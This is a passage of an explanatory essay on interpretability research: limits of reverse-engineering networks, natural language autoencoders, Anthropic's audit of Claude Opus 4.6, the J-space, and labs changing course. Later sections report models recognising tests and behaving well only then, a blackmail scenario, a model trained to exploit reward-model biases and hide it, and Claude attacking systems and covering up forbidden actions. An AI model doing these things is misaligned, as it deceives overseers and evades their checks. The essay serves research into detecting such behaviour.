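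Bushnaq thinks the rest has a short description because networks work well on new inputs. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as many as GPT-3 has weights, could match the internet text it was fitted to, but it would fail on new text because it would be little more than a lookup table. Bushnaq argues that if a network has more weights than training examples and still works on new examples, its algorithm must have a description shorter than its weights.

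That condition doesn't hold for current language models. The smaller Apertus model trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. Its success on new text shows that training produced a description much shorter than the training data, which we already knew from the size of the weights. It doesn't show that the weights themselves have a much shorter description.

His other argument comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6, because only the product matters, so the network has two weights but only one effective parameter. Large networks have many more redundancies like this, and Bushnaq says training finds solutions with far fewer effective parameters than weights. This argument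 doesn't depend on how much training data there is.

His opponent in the debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, replied that people might still not understand a short description. Strong chess players memorise how to play certain endgames, which may have no short description. A commenter added that reducing a trillion parameters to an effective 100 million would still leave far too many for a person to follow.

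Experiments on trained networks give mixed support to the idea of a short program. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature to add 6 and 9 and to work out the year of a journal volume, as we would expect if a general procedure worked on different facts. But the same model connected Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly, so facts and reasoning aren't neatly separated. Othello-GPT is harder to reconcile with Bushnaq's view, because random games involve no facts about the world and the network still seems to use a long list of local rules. If a network does this when a short program is available, we can't assume that it processes language with a short program.

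Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language, which would fill three of our books. If a model's knowledge of language were similar in size, it would be short enough to read, but nobody has shown that it is that compact or that it can be separated from the model's knowledge of facts.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

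Even a short, readable account of a network might not be the only one. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it might check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both methods always give the same answer, so we have to look at the intermediate steps to tell which one the network uses.

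Researchers often do this with an interchange intervention, a form of patching that tests a proposed algorithm. They replace one intermediate value in the algorithm with its value from another input and note the new answer. They then make the corresponding change to the network's activations and check whether the network gives the same answer. The score is the share of tests in which the answers match.

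*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can match the same network. One algorithm can also match several sets of directions in the activations equally well. An explanation with a perfect score may therefore not be the only one that fits the tests. More tests might distinguish between the candidates, but this is not guaranteed. Whether this matters depends on the explanation's purpose, since someone who only needs to predict the effects of the interventions tested could use any of the candidates.

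Sutter and colleagues proved something more general about the map that connects an algorithm to a network. To test an algorithm, we have to decide which part of the activations stands for each of its intermediate values. Most studies use a linear map, which can rotate the activations but not rearrange them in more complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues allowed any map that can be reversed. They proved that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

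- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

We can see why from the pair of sentences in which either John or Mary gives the other a drink. One possible algorithm first records whether the name before "gave" is the first or the second of the two introduced, then outputs the other name. Suppose the network doesn't do this, but its activations differ for every sentence. A complicated enough map could identify the sentence from the activations and calculate the record itself. After we change the record, the map could produce activations that make the network output the name the algorithm would. The network would then pass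 every test for the algorithm, even though the map calculated the record.

The researchers tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned to complete such sentences correctly. Yet with a sufficiently complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random, so a high score in this setting doesn't show what a model has learned.

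The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a reasonable number of examples. When the researchers tested the map on names they hadn't used to fit it, the score was low, so the map hadn't captured a general rule about names. Linear maps also did much better on trained models than on random ones, and their scores roughly followed the 410-million-weight model's progress on the task. We would expect this if linear maps were detecting something the model had learned, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they can do some of the task themselves.

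The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in some models with large vocabularies, though in practice models seem able to produce every token. The freedom to use any map matters much more. If we don't limit the map, we learn almost nothing from a perfect match, but if we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these two problems.

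One possible compromise is to count the length of the map as part of the explanation, as in a two-part code. A map that stores the answer for every sentence would then make the explanation very long. Researchers have tried similar penalties for probes but haven't agreed on the right one. The experiment that swapped Texas for California is less open to this objection, because it replaced one component of the activations with another and didn't need an elaborate map.

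### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

A small circuit might exist but be impractical to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for networks made only of MLP layers. They call a set of neurons sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The whole network is always sufficient, so the hard part is finding a smaller set. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets, and each extra neuron doubles the number.

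One paper proves that, for a single input, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed circuit, but if P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no method can quickly find one in every case. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem is harder if the circuit has to work for all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through a vast number of them. The smallest circuit is also hard to approximate, in all five senses of approximation that the paper considers.

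Labelling parts is a much easier problem than finding the smallest circuit for a task, because a computer can quickly find neurons that are strongly active on one list of inputs and not on another. Adolfi and colleagues also show how to find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal changes the answer. This is feasible because, if a network with no neurons gives a different answer from the full one, removing neurons one at a time must change the answer at some step. The neurons left just before the first change form a quasi-minimal circuit, though many of them may not be needed.

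Common automatic methods work in much the same way. They remove one part after another, and leave each one out if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why such methods often find circuits that contain unnecessary parts, or that work on the test examples but fail elsewhere.

These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every possible network, but trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Training a neural network is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works well. The single-input versions can also be translated into satisfiability problems, a class of logic problems for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier to analyse, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs treat each neuron as a separate part, so they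 apply to the MLP layers of a transformer but not directly to learned features or components of the weights. An explanation can also be useful without using the smallest possible circuit.

None of these results proves that a complete readable account of a language model is impossible. The theorem about maps gives us reason to distrust some evidence for an explanation, and the complexity results suggest that finding an explanation will be slow. The length argument comes closest to proving impossibility, but it depends on how much of a model consists of facts.

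### How much understanding is enough

Bushnaq proposed a demanding test of whether researchers understand language models. To pass, they would have to code a reasonably good one by hand, as an ordinary Python program, without training a network. They would use algorithms they had learned from studying trained models. He compared these algorithms to the fast Fourier transform, a method for analysing signals that someone had to invent but that programmers can now write from memory.

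By this standard, researchers had achieved very little by 2023. Bushnaq thought they had probably explained only one network correctly, the one that adds modulo 113, and a later dispute about its intermediate steps has made even that example less certain. Bushnaq blamed the lack of progress on the choice of parts. Someone who studied a laptop by asking whether a particular transistor belonged to the web browser would get nowhere. They would first have to work out how patterns of transistor activity correspond to program code, and could then study each program separately. Cammarata's more recent case for neurons suggests that they may be the right parts after all, but labelling neurons is still far from describing the program that a network runs.

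Segerie thought it would be easier to write such a program from scratch than to extract it from GPT-4. He compared extracting it to repairing a large code base that nobody fully understands, when rewriting the faulty section might be quicker. This points to a weakness in Bushnaq's test, because a program that talks would show that its programmers knew one way to process language, but a particular model might use another. We would still have to compare the program's intermediate steps with the model's activations.

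*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a more gradual approach to what it calls the field's greatest ambition. The approach replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and describes each of the transcoder's features in words. A language model then uses the descriptions to predict how active each feature should be, and these predictions replace the real values. This would directly test whether the descriptions are good enough to run the layer. But the result would still depend on a second language model that nobody can fully read. Tigges and colleagues' simulation test has the same limitation.

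Others accept less than a complete readable account. Lillicrap and Kording recommend focusing on the training objective, the network's design and the learning rule, all of which people can write down and use to build better networks. Adolfi and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a computer can answer in a reasonable time and that still help predict or control a network. An engineer who wants to correct one kind of mistake may only need to know which part of the model causes it.

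A partial account is less helpful to someone who wants to rule out bad behaviour in untested situations. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for a network that finds the largest of four numbers, but no comparable proof exists for a large model. Bushnaq and Segerie both doubted that a deceptive model would have a separate part for lying that researchers could find and label. Bushnaq said a model could lie using the same skills it uses to predict people and get on with them. He concluded that researchers need a much deeper theory of how networks represent goals. Segerie preferred to divide work into small steps that people can check, and to monitor the reasoning that models write out.

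## What reading activations has shown in deployed models

Monitoring a model's written reasoning only works if the text contains the information that matters. Anthropic has therefore tried to read what its Claude models represent but don't write down. It has used the results to examine models before release, and these examinations show what incomplete readings can be used for.

### Turning an activation into text

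It takes a trained researcher to interpret an attribution graph or a list of sparse autoencoder features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces ordinary text instead. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. The target reads a text as usual, and the researchers record its activation at one token, typically from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
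2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a token in its prompt, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation.

The last two copies are trained to minimise the same reconstruction error as a sparse autoencoder, ‖h − ĥ‖², but with a piece of text in place of the list of active features. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes an explanation more likely if it leads to a smaller error. Because nobody knows what an activation means, the verbaliser has to learn without being given correct explanations.

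The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has not been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a token, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of texts written by another Claude model. After this stage, the rebuilt activations account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the originals, where 0% would mean always guessing the average activation. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80%.

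### Why readable text can be wrong

The training score depends only on the rebuilt activation, so the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code in which, for example, "cheese" stood for Russian. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes would break a code that relied on particular words or their order, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

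The explanations also contain invented details. One explanation, for a poem about a rabbit, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split explanations into claims and compare each one with the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

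A claim in an explanation was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

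These checks work only for claims about the text. If an explanation describes a plan or a suspicion, researchers can't check it against the text. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the verbaliser can invent the thinking they want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept both points. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

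The researchers also tested the explanations on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a model that just read the prompt would probably do well on all five tasks. These scores therefore can't show that the method reveals anything new.

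### Editing an explanation

A stronger test is to change an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation.

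The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other attempts were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers completely replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The activation evidently affects the rhyme, but the explanation captures only part of how it does so.

Adding a mouse to an activation might only make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoided. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't name any number,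 so it must have affected something the model uses to choose between odd and even. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method on Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even before that word. In four other conversations, the explanations named the language of the reply long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is the best-confirmed reading in the audit, because the training examples are evidence that doesn't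 depend on the explanations.

The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but one explanation included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result doesn't reliably show how it will behave elsewhere.

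To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model judge whether the explanation for each token showed awareness of a test. They counted a response if at least one of its explanations did. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. The table combines their figures with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

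| Where the responses came from | Responses showing awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Anthropic's own use of Claude for coding | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations with users | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The 4% is two of 50 conversations, both about designing tests.

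The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, sampling 50 tokens per response would flag 26% of responses, while sampling ten would flag about 6%. We should therefore compare the rows, and not read 26% as the share of problems on which the model believed it was being tested.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measurement changed when the belief should. One check was the difference in measured awareness between tests and real use. For another, they took a direction that represented being tested and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. On all six sets of problems they tried, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Finally, they rewrote the prompts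 of 11 tests to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Together, these checks are good evidence that the explanations pick up something related to recognising a test, but they don't show that the method catches every case. In the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model's own writing revealed it. The 50 random tokens often didn't include the place where the model wrote down its suspicion, and even explanations for tokens right next to that place didn't mention it. An explanation with no sign of suspicion is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

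### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the method could help an auditor explain a model's strange behaviour. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models give recipes with chocolate higher scores.

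The auditors were AI agents that could question the model, and they succeeded if they found the motive behind all these habits. Without access to the training data, agents using the explanations succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents using other tools, including sparse autoencoders. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well, and the explanations gave them no further advantage.

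The verbaliser in this experiment began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the invented study. It might have mentioned the study when the activation it was reading only related to chocolate. That mention would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't prove that the altered model was using the study at that moment.

Auditors can also use neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in open models before and after further training, and used the differences to find hidden behaviours. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most appear to hide it instead. A developer who relied only on the model's answers could easily miss this.

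### Claude's J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small internal workspace where it can hold and manipulate ideas without putting them into words. Anthropic calls it the J-space, after the Jacobian lens that researchers used to find it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a network's output changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*), which gives one matrix per layer. Researchers use these matrices to read the concepts in an activation.

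AInauten's *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* describes a test in which researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Concepts related to the bridge and to California appeared in the J-space. This shows that an instruction can keep a concept active without it appearing in the output. The researchers changed the prompt, not the J-space, so the test can't show whether Claude uses such concepts to reach an answer.

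Averaging can also distort the reading. Suppose a small change to an activation affects the score for "bridge" at rates of 1, 2 and 3 in three places, for an average of 2. If a fourth, noisy place has a rate of 50, the average rises to 14. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, so the original must have missed some.

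Much of the attention went to a comparison with consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities between the J-space and this workspace. Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. But a similar organisation doesn't show that a model has experiences, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything.

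AInauten complained that the talk of hidden thoughts and consciousness seemed like publicity, but considered the underlying work important. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, questioned what was new, since Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lens only lists concepts and natural language autoencoders only describe them, so neither shows the algorithm that uses them, unlike an attribution graph.

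### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work on practical safety problems instead and measure its progress by whether its methods solved them. It argued, among other things, that complete reverse-engineering is too hard, would take too long and isn't needed for many useful applications.

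Some of the difficulties come from the methods. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts may compensate. Other difficulties come from how people now use models, because a model that works for hours, writes out its reasoning and calls other programs runs a much more complicated process than one that predicts a single word. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed by its own and others' progress. It doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could work eventually, but its leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

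The argument about time would hold even if the project were feasible. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in two to five years.

Its main example of a useful but partial understanding is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. Researchers computed a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised a test, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler method.

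Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by splitting them into readable parts. Over the past year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of detail.

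Lindsey emphasises urgency as a reason to do other work before seeking a full account of a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. These concerns would apply whether a full account was impossible or only 20 years away.

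Google DeepMind's disappointment is some evidence of difficulty, because the team had tried the ambitious approach and had good reason to want it to work. Anthropic's stated reasons more strongly reflect what its researchers need now. Whether full understanding is needed depends on the task. Subtracting one direction was enough to repair a test, but it can't guarantee good behaviour.

### Teams that still want a full account

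Some researchers think the change of direction is a mistake. One reader argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps. A longtime critic of the field welcomed the announcement and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

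Goodfire is still pursuing the ambitious goal. Cammarata thinks its prospects are much better than he had feared, and wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons on a very large scale. If he is right, Google DeepMind's disappointment comes partly from the years researchers spent on sparse autoencoders, and better results could come fairly quickly. So far, his evidence is mostly about individual neurons, not the long tasks Google DeepMind lists as an obstacle.

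ARC also continues to work towards complete explanations, starting with very small networks. Anthropic still does some work on the subject too. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues described reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope for the field. They studied the obstacles to this in a one-layer transformer, where they could break the computation into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.
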